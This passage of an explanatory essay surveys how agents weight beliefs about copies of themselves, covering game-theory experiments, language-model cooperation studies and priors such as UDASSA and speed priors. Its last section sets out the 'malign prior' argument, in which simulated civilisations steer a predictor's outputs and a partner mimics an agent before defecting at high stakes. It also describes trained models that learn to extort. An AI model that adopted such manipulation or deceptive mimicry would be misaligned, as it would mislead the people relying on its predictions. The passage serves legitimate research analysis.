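A toy version shows why such a score can support cooperation. Each player picks a threshold and cooperates if the score is at or below it. The score is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. A player who lowers its threshold to 0.9 creates a gap of 0.1. It gains 0.2 points by defecting 20% of the time, but loses 0.3 because its partner now defects 10% of the time. Mutual cooperation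 is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium, although mutual defection is one too.

Changing a policy changes the similarity score, which affects the partner's move, so the policy's designer can influence that move without any evidential reasoning. The measure of similarity matters a great deal, however. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the opponent could limit it to.

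The networks played a harder version in which cooperating and defecting each require producing a complicated function. Full mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and full mutual defection −5. Networks that started from random settings and took turns improving against each other generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. After the same alternating training, 26 of these runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff was −2.77.

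The extra training helped because cooperating only with similar partners benefits a network only if its partner does the same, which a random network almost never does. Even so, the networks soon lost some of their cooperation. The experiment shows that networks can learn to use a similarity score, but the experimenters supplied the score and the initial training in using it. The networks did not need any belief about sharing a policy with their partners.

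### Inferring shared values

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) simulates an agent that must infer which players are like it. This "Bayesian Reciprocator" values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff multiplied by b, its probability that the other player has the same utility function. The other types a player might be include selfish players and altruists who value everyone's payoff equally. If the agent can give up 1 so that another player gains 3, giving is worth 3b − 1, so it gives when b exceeds 1/3.

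The agent updates b by Bayes' rule. A refusal to give suggests that the other player is selfish, but if the agent has just refused, the other could also be a fellow reciprocator refusing in return. Over 20 simulated interactions, the agent quickly identified selfish players but took longer to tell reciprocators from altruists. In evolutionary competition, it beat standard strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

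Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the starting value of b to 0.5 by hand, to encourage early cooperation, and leave learning it to future work. They report that other starting values give similar results. By contrast, a small change in the copy weight can switch two ideal agents from permanent defection to permanent cooperation. One likely reason the starting value of b matters less is that many of their simulations vary the game. An agent with b = 0.3 would not give up 1 so that another agent gains 3, but it would give up 2 so that the other gains 7, which would show other agents what type it is.

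The agent does infer from evidence whether its partner is similar to it, but only in values, not in policy. Its designers wrote both the hypothesis "same as me" and the rule for acting on it. The agent never treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's, so its cooperation is a form of reciprocity.

### Foundation models and the universe mixture

Meulemans and colleagues draw an analogy between their universe mixture and foundation models, the large predictive models behind current AI systems. A single network trained on records of an agent's actions and observations learns to predict both. Like the mixture, it assigns probabilities to its own next action, and its prediction of the next observation can depend on the action it has just taken. Its predictions change as the history grows, much as the weights of universes change under Bayes' rule. If similar agents tended to act alike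 in the training data, the model could learn this pattern and behave as if it had a coupled prior.

The analogy is loose in places. A network's implicit weights depend on its data and architecture, and are not guaranteed to include a grain of truth. Developers also usually follow predictive training with reinforcement learning. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this stage typically uses the predictive model only as a starting point for the policy, not to anticipate the future. Their 2025 paper proves theorems about ideal agents and does not test trained systems.

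Several of the same researchers, from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, later trained small sequence models on a 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemma (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*). Each model played half its games against another learning model and half against simple opponents, whose randomly drawn chances of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The models had to infer from play which kind of opponent they were facing.

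One of the two training methods closely follows the theory. The model predicts actions, observations and rewards together, simulates continuations of the game, and favours actions that lead to high rewards in its own simulations:

new probability of action ∝ predicted probability × exp(β × estimated value)

Here β controls how strongly estimated value counts. The researchers then retrain the model on the resulting games and repeat the process.

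With both methods, the models learned to cooperate, and Weis and colleagues traced how. A model trained only against the simple opponents learned to identify its opponent and adapt within a game. A new model trained against a frozen version of this one learned to extort it, making cooperation the frozen model's best response while taking the larger share of the reward. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

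This mechanism is closer to reciprocity than to a belief in a shared policy. Models that were told at the start of each game who their opponent was ended up defecting. If their cooperation had depended on recognising a similar agent, telling them that the other player was also a learner probably would not have ended it. Models that trained only against another learner also ended up defecting.

### Telling language models how similar they are

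Language models allow a different kind of test, because experimenters can tell them about their partner. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, without such information, recent models consistently defect in one-round social dilemmas. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, with X ranging from 0 to 100. They used the payoffs of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma above and sampled each decision ten times.

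Six of the models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero as the score rose further. GPT-4o, the oldest model, mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

In their written reasoning, many models treat the score as the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. They then need an assumption about what it does otherwise. Most often they assume that it defects, but a few assume that it does the opposite of what they do. The assumption affects the value of defecting:

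| Score | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting if the other agent otherwise defects | Value of defecting if it otherwise does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Cooperation is the better choice above 50% under the more common assumption and above 75% under the other. The copy hypothesis also has a 50% threshold in a single round.

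Other results suggest that models calculate with the score. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and for lone defection to 6, the calculated threshold fell to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%. In Chicken, where two drivers crash if neither swerves, Gemma never swerved at 0% similarity, which makes sense if a completely different driver will make the opposite choice. The models' reasoning often mentions their own payoff and rarely the joint payoff, which is evidence against altruism as the explanation.

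But most of the models were influenced by the score even when it was meaningless. In one condition, the prompt said the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, and Gemini and Claude still responded to it. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, but when the score was 100%, they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the agents differed, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero.

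The models also judged similarity poorly. Kundu and colleagues had them read one another's answers and explanations and estimate how similar they were. Their estimates were high even for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which their answers often differed. When the similarity score was their measured agreement on those questions, the models earned an average of 1.02 points, barely more than they would have earned from mutual defection. When it was their own estimate, they earned 1.62. Overestimating similarity helped them here only because their partners tended to cooperate too.

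These experiments show that many models can reason from a stated correlation. They do not show that the models have learned to believe they share a policy with similar players, because the prompt supplies the correlation and the models may be repeating human arguments for cooperating with such players. Defection without a similarity score also does not imply a low copy weight, since a model that reasons causally would defect whatever its copy weight. GPT-5.4 mini's written reasoning at 100% similarity follows this pattern.

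Telling a model that it faces itself tells it both who the other agent is and how that agent will act. Cuhel, Za and Panos (2026) separated the two in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. When the other agent's decisions were correlated with their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. This agrees with the theory, in which identity matters only as evidence of correlation. But here too the experimenters told the models whether the other agent would reach the same conclusion, so the prompt can explain the cooperation.

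### Language models that play themselves

Another approach is to compare how a model plays against itself and against other models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) does this for 16 models. Most cooperate with themselves about as often as with other models, or more often.

Either a preference for similar partners or reciprocity could produce this pattern. A cooperative model that responds to its partner's behaviour will cooperate more with an equally cooperative partner than with a harsher one. The same paper reports that Anthropic's most advanced models always cooperated with a player who always cooperates, and cooperated much less with one who always defects. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18%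 with extortionate ones. Because partners' behaviour has such large effects, a difference between self-play and play against others is weak evidence that models recognise themselves.

### Inferring similarity from a shared history

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, return to the idea of an agent that predicts its own actions. They find that foundation-model agents that plan optimally converge to stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. They attribute this to each agent inferring from behaviour whether the other is similar, then treating its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents make this inference from the interaction histories available when they make their final decision.

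Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing a learned belief about sharing a policy, because the agents must judge similarity for themselves. But cooperation alone cannot confirm that such a belief caused it. The models that Weis and colleagues trained also converged to cooperation, but through mutual extortion, and foundation models have learned from a great deal of human writing about cooperation.

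### What would separate the explanations?

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) propose experiments that change something relevant to one motive but not another. For example, researchers can vary whether the partner will find out what the agent did. This should matter to an agent that hopes for something in return, but not to one that simply cares about its partner. Researchers can also make a copy's reward conflict with the agent's own. An agent that cares about its group should still help the copy, while one that helps copies only because they share its goals should stop.

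Perrault and Wilder warn that describing a partner differently may change both what an agent expects from the partner and how much it cares about the partner's welfare. If cooperation rises with the similarity score, the rise alone therefore doesn't show whether expectations or concern for the partner caused it. They tried their designs on frontier models in a simulated economy where models do tasks to pay for their own computing, and found that different models cooperate for different reasons. Changes in framing can also greatly alter the models' behaviour, so they expect results from one setting to transfer poorly to others.

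An experiment to isolate a belief in a shared policy would need a single round with no later contact, to rule out reciprocity. Agents would have to infer similarity from records of past decisions, not from hints in the prompt. One partner's record could match the agent's own unusual choices, while another's would be just as cooperative but match only by chance. As a further check, an agent that uses the correlation should defect against a partner who reliably does the opposite, while a generous agent might still cooperate. Training agents from scratch on games, as Weis and colleagues did, would rule out imitation of human text.

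Researchers could also measure the belief in any model that predicts actions and observations together. They would insert "cooperate" as the model's own move, record the probability it gives to its partner's cooperation, and repeat this with "defect". A higher probability after "cooperate" would show that the model believes the two moves go together, even if it reasons causally and defects. It might believe this because it thinks its move causes its partner's, as in the copying environment. Researchers could check for this with the same coin-toss test, by telling the model that a private coin had chosen its move.

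The same measurement could show whether training produces something like a copy weight. Researchers would train several models, varying the proportion of copies among each model's partners. They would also make sure every model sometimes cooperates, because games without cooperation provide no data on what accompanies it. If the models learn a copy weight, those that met more copies in training should show a larger difference when they face a new partner with no shared history.

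## What other ways of setting the weights have been proposed?

Training shapes an agent's expectations about copies of itself indirectly, through the partners it meets, but the designer of an ideal agent has to write those expectations into the prior. Under the Solomonoff prior, they depend on program length, and therefore on the reference machine. Other proposals either build in an assumption about how similar agents are or change what a hypothesis describes.

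### Building in a view of similarity

A designer can give policies and environments independent weights, as in a decoupled prior. Universes with two identical agents still get positive weight, but the agent treats the match as a coincidence. For example, if a policy has weight 1/100 for each player, both players have it with probability 1/10,000. Meulemans and colleagues point out that under such a prior, the weights on the agent's own policy make no difference to a perfect planner. Those weights can still affect an agent that plans a few steps ahead and relies on a prediction of its own behaviour after that.

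One proposal is to add an explicit copy hypothesis, which gives weight α to universes where the other player has the same policy. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But the universes with different agents can together still outweigh those with a copy, as calculated earlier, so simplicity supports a positive α but not necessarily a large one.

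The copy hypothesis also doesn't cover partial resemblance. A partner that makes this decision with the same subroutine as the agent but differs in some irrelevant habit counts as unrelated to the agent, even though its choice is as closely tied to the agent's as a copy's would be. A designer could add hypotheses for partial resemblance, but each would need its own weight.

Giving all agents the same prior solves a different problem, that of agents disagreeing about what would happen if one of them acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if agents share a mixture that contains a grain of truth, they eventually come close to an embedded equilibrium of a repeated game. In such an equilibrium, all agents judge untried actions by a common method. A shared prior also lets copies switch to cooperation in the same round, but they never switch if the prior's copy weight is too low.

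A designer can also specify which relations between agents are possible. Meulemans and colleagues define a set of permitted universes and a probability distribution q over them. The restrictions might come from nature, as with genetic relatives, or from a designer who makes an AI system play against itself. In this setting the agents already know one another's policies, and they use q only to judge actions they never take under their own policies.

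Suppose both players cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which earns them 2 each. A player considering defection uses q to find d, the probability that the other player defects given that the first does. Defecting is then worth d × 1 + (1 − d) × 3 = 3 − 2d, so cooperation is stable if d is at least 1/2. If q describes self-play, d is close to 1 and defecting is worth about 1. If d is 0.3, defecting is worth 2.4, which is more than the 2 from cooperating, so cooperation is not stable.

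| | Inclusion | Proportion | Independence from the machine | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent weights** | Yes, but matching policies look like luck | No weight on any link between agents | The lack of a link holds on every machine | The agent learns from others' moves, never from its own |
| **Copy hypothesis** | Yes, for exact copies | The designer picks α | α is fixed, but the weight of "always defect" can vary | Two copies can recover only if α is above the threshold |
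| **Shared prior** | Depends on the prior | Depends on the prior | Someone must pick one machine for everyone | Depends on the prior, but copies change their beliefs together |
| **Distribution q** | Only for universes the designer permits | The designer picks q | Yes, unless q itself uses program length | None, because q covers only actions the agent never takes |

### UDASSA

UDASSA assigns weights to observer-moments, which are stretches of someone's experience so short that nothing perceptible changes during them. The name stands for "universal distribution" (Solomonoff's prior) plus "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai proposed it, and Hal Finney described it in *UD + ASSA* (2005) and *Summary of UDASSA*. The weight of an observer-moment is the probability that a universal machine prints its description when given a random program. Under UDASSA, people should reason as if their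 present moment were drawn at random according to these weights.

*Summary of UDASSA* conjectures that most of the weight on observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks out the observer. The length of a hypothesis therefore includes the bits needed to locate the observer as well as those needed to specify the universe.

Suppose two universes each have a 100-bit program and about a million places (2^20), so each place has a 20-bit address. One observer has a certain experience in the first universe, and 1,024 exact copies of that observer have it in the second.

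- One observer: 2^(−100) × 2^(−20) = 2^(−120)
- 1,024 copies: 1,024 × 2^(−120) = 2^(−110)

Someone with this experience should think the crowded universe 1,024 times as probable as the other, because each copy counts, even an exact one. If the crowded universe's program were five bits longer, the factor would be 32.

The result changes if a shorter instruction can find an observer. Suppose a five-bit instruction, such as "take the first observer to evolve", finds one with this experience in either universe. It contributes 2^(−105) to each universe's total, far more than all the addresses together. The other 1,023 copies then make the crowded universe only about 3% more probable.

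No one seems to have derived a copy weight from UDASSA, so its consequences for similar agents are tentative. In the twin problem, the agent's experience occurs twice in a universe with two copies and once in a universe with a stranger, assuming that an experience includes the way the agent reasons. If the addresses are equally long, UDASSA would therefore double the odds of the copy hypothesis. On the earlier machine with the 11-bit copy instruction, this one-bit change would raise the copy weight from 1/2,048 to 2/2,049, slightly above the threshold of 1/1,025. Two copies that would otherwise have defected forever would then cooperate after 21 rounds.

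Copies whose addresses differ in length can agree to a policy that makes them worse off overall. Suppose one copy's address is three bits shorter than the other's. Each copy then thinks it is eight times as likely to have the short address as the long one, even though they have identical evidence. If a policy would give the copy with the short address 1 point and take 5 from the other, each copy expects to gain 8/9 × 1 − 1/9 × 5 = 1/3 of a point from it, although together they would lose four points.

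Dai later moved away from UDASSA, as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* records. One of the objections in Dai's *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007) is that there are infinitely many universal machines and therefore infinitely many universal distributions. An objective measure would require showing that one machine is uniquely suitable, and Dai adds that "we don't even know what that justification might look like". *Summary of UDASSA* relies on all these distributions agreeing to within constant factors, which is too weak a guarantee for the twin problem.

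### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to remove the extra bits a hypothesis needs to locate the observer. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the results of computations together, instead of what one agent sees. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe runs. The agent is wherever the universe runs the agent's source code, so the hypothesis needs no separate rule to connect the laws of physics to the agent's observations.

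The universe counts as running a program if the physical world depends on the program's output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp were equally likely to be on whatever the output, that limit would be 1.

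The test makes sense only if the agent is uncertain what the program outputs. An infra-Bayesian agent represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set.

When this agent considers a policy, it supposes that its source code follows that policy wherever the universe actually runs it. An exact copy with the same history therefore makes the same choice, and the agent doesn't need to treat its own action as evidence. But it still needs a prior over universes with and without copies. The usual choice is a simplicity prior, which again depends on the choice of reference machine.

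The theory's implications for agents with similar but different code seem unresolved. A hypothesis could link the outputs of two different programs, but the prior would then have to assign a weight to such links, much as it does to copies.

The theory also restricts what its agents can value. Under it, running more computations can never make things worse, so a selfish agent can never regard an extra copy of itself as bad, whatever that copy experiences.

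### Proof-based agents

Proof-based agents use logic to decide what counts as the same agent. Such an agent has access to its own source code and to a program that describes the universe. For each action, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if my program outputs this action, my reward is r". It then takes the action with the highest proven reward.

In the twin problem, both programs have the same code, so the agent can prove that their outputs match. It can then prove that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates. The same reasoning works if the other program has different code but provably gives the same output, so the agent in effect treats every such program as itself.

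If an agent that reasons from proofs could prove that it won't defect, it could also prove "if I defect, my reward is a million", because a false statement implies anything. Some versions avoid this problem by having the agent take an action as soon as it proves that it won't take that action. No such proof can then exist, provided that the proof system proves only true statements.

If the agent knows the universe's program, it needs no weight for similarity. Otherwise it needs a prior over universe programs, and its copy weight is the total weight of the programs in which the other player provably makes the same choice. This total is at least as large as the weight on identical code, but it depends on what the agent can prove, and no algorithm can recognise every pair of equivalent programs. The method also gives no credit for partial similarity, even to a partner that would make the same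 choice 99% of the time.

Updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything, faces a similar difficulty. Its supporters hope that agents with somewhat different code would still be linked closely enough to cooperate. If they aren't, an agent with slightly unusual code might do best by defecting against a population of identical agents.

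### Speed priors

The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so a short program counts as simple even if it runs for a trillion years. A speed prior penalises long computations. The essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a version that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With logarithms to base 2, this gives:

weight = 2^(−length) ÷ running time

Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

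This rule gives low weight to careful reasoners. Suppose a planner takes 2^30 steps, about a billion, to choose its moves. A program that is 20 bits longer but produces the same moves in 2^5 steps is 32 times as probable. An ideal agent with a universal prior never finishes its calculations, so a speed prior gives it no weight and fails the inclusion requirement. Even a limited agent takes longer to act than any hypothesis it first simulates in full, so it can't fully simulate itself before acting.

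No one seems to have worked out what this implies for beliefs about copies, but the penalty may be small. The agent's own running time cancels because it is part of every universe the agent considers, just as the length of its program cancelled earlier. If the other player is a copy and takes another 2^30 steps, the total time doubles, which adds a one-bit penalty compared with a universe where the other player is a fast stranger. On the machine with the 10-bit copy instruction, that bit could make the agent defect permanently instead of eventually cooperating.

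But if the copies are deterministic and face the same situation, a program for a universe can work out their move once and use it for both. The copy then adds almost no running time, whereas an equally slow stranger needs its own calculation. A speed prior might therefore favour copies over equally slow strangers, and leave the odds between copies and fast strangers about the same.

### The malign-prior argument

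Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that agents in simple universes could steer the predictions of anyone who uses a Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers speed priors as a possible defence against this. If Christiano is right, giving more weight to universes full of agents could be dangerous.

Suppose we use the prior to predict what a certain person will type. One program simulates our universe and picks out the typing, but specifying how to do this is complicated. Another program simulates a universe with very simple laws, where intelligent life eventually evolves, and reads its predictions from one place in it. The essay's example is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. It estimates that the rules, a starting pattern and an instruction for reading one cell would take about 16 bytes, and gives a range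 of 10 to 1,000 bytes for universes of this kind.

The inhabitants could work out that their universe contributes to other people's predictions. They could simulate our world and put accurate predictions in the place that the program reads, so that their universe kept its weight while less accurate hypotheses lost theirs. When someone used the prior for an important decision, the inhabitants could change the prediction to suit themselves.

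They wouldn't need to predict everything well. They could concentrate on people whose reference machine gives their universe a short code, perhaps between one in a million and one in a billion, and on important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Together these figures, which are the essay's guesses, give an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

The essay doesn't discuss beliefs about similar agents, so any connection is tentative. Raising α alone doesn't necessarily help the manipulators, because it only moves weight from strangers to copies. But choosing a machine with short codes for agents in general could make the manipulators' universes simpler too. They could also exploit an agent that trusts its copies. They could make its partner match its moves for 20 rounds, which would convince the agent that it had met a copy, and then have the partner defect when the stakes were high. The agent would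 find out that its partner wasn't a copy only after the defection.

One objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns malign must be longer than one that only predicts well. According to the essay, the program doesn't need to contain this plan, because the inhabitants come up with it themselves. Another objection is that simulating other universes would take resources the inhabitants could use elsewhere. This might deter some of them, but the amount needed is largely fixed, and they could spread it over many universes they hope to influence.

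Civilisations with different aims might also cancel each other out, though the simplest could dominate because weights fall exponentially with complexity. Even a hundred equally influential civilisations could take turns by each interfering with a probability of 1%.

Users of the prior could defend themselves against manipulators by choosing their reference machine at random, for example by using precise historical data that would take a lot of computation to simulate. The manipulators then wouldn't know which users to target. But copies that choose their machines separately could end up with different copy weights and so fail to cooperate.

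A speed prior, which gives less weight to slower programs, might help because the inhabitants would have to evolve, discover their laws of physics and simulate other universes before they could predict anything. But some universes might produce fast reasoners. The essay also cites Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program may still run slower programs inside it, since finding a faster one can take more time than it saves, so manipulation could still be possible.

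Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesian physicalism, argues in a review posted below the essay that the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's prior. It could affect any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and observations. A hypothesis of this kind without manipulators needs many bits to locate the agent in its world. Manipulators can make their simulated agent much easier to locate, which gives their hypothesis an advantage. Kosoy therefore expects that a reliable defence must avoid such hypotheses, as infra-Bayesian physicalism does.

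Another commenter doubts that a sensible reasoner would act on such an argument, since most people would not stab their families because of a theory about distant universes. The commenter suggests that an AI system could stop and ask for guidance whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy replies that a system that stopped for every small conflict would never act. If it ignored small conflicts, the malign hypotheses would still outweigh the others, because they would explain much more of what the system sees.

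Kosoy's diagnosis seems to apply to UDASSA, which gives an observer less weight the longer the description needed to locate it. It may also apply to the universes of Meulemans and colleagues. These contain the agent, but each is a probability distribution over one agent's actions and percepts, so its program has to specify which agent that is.
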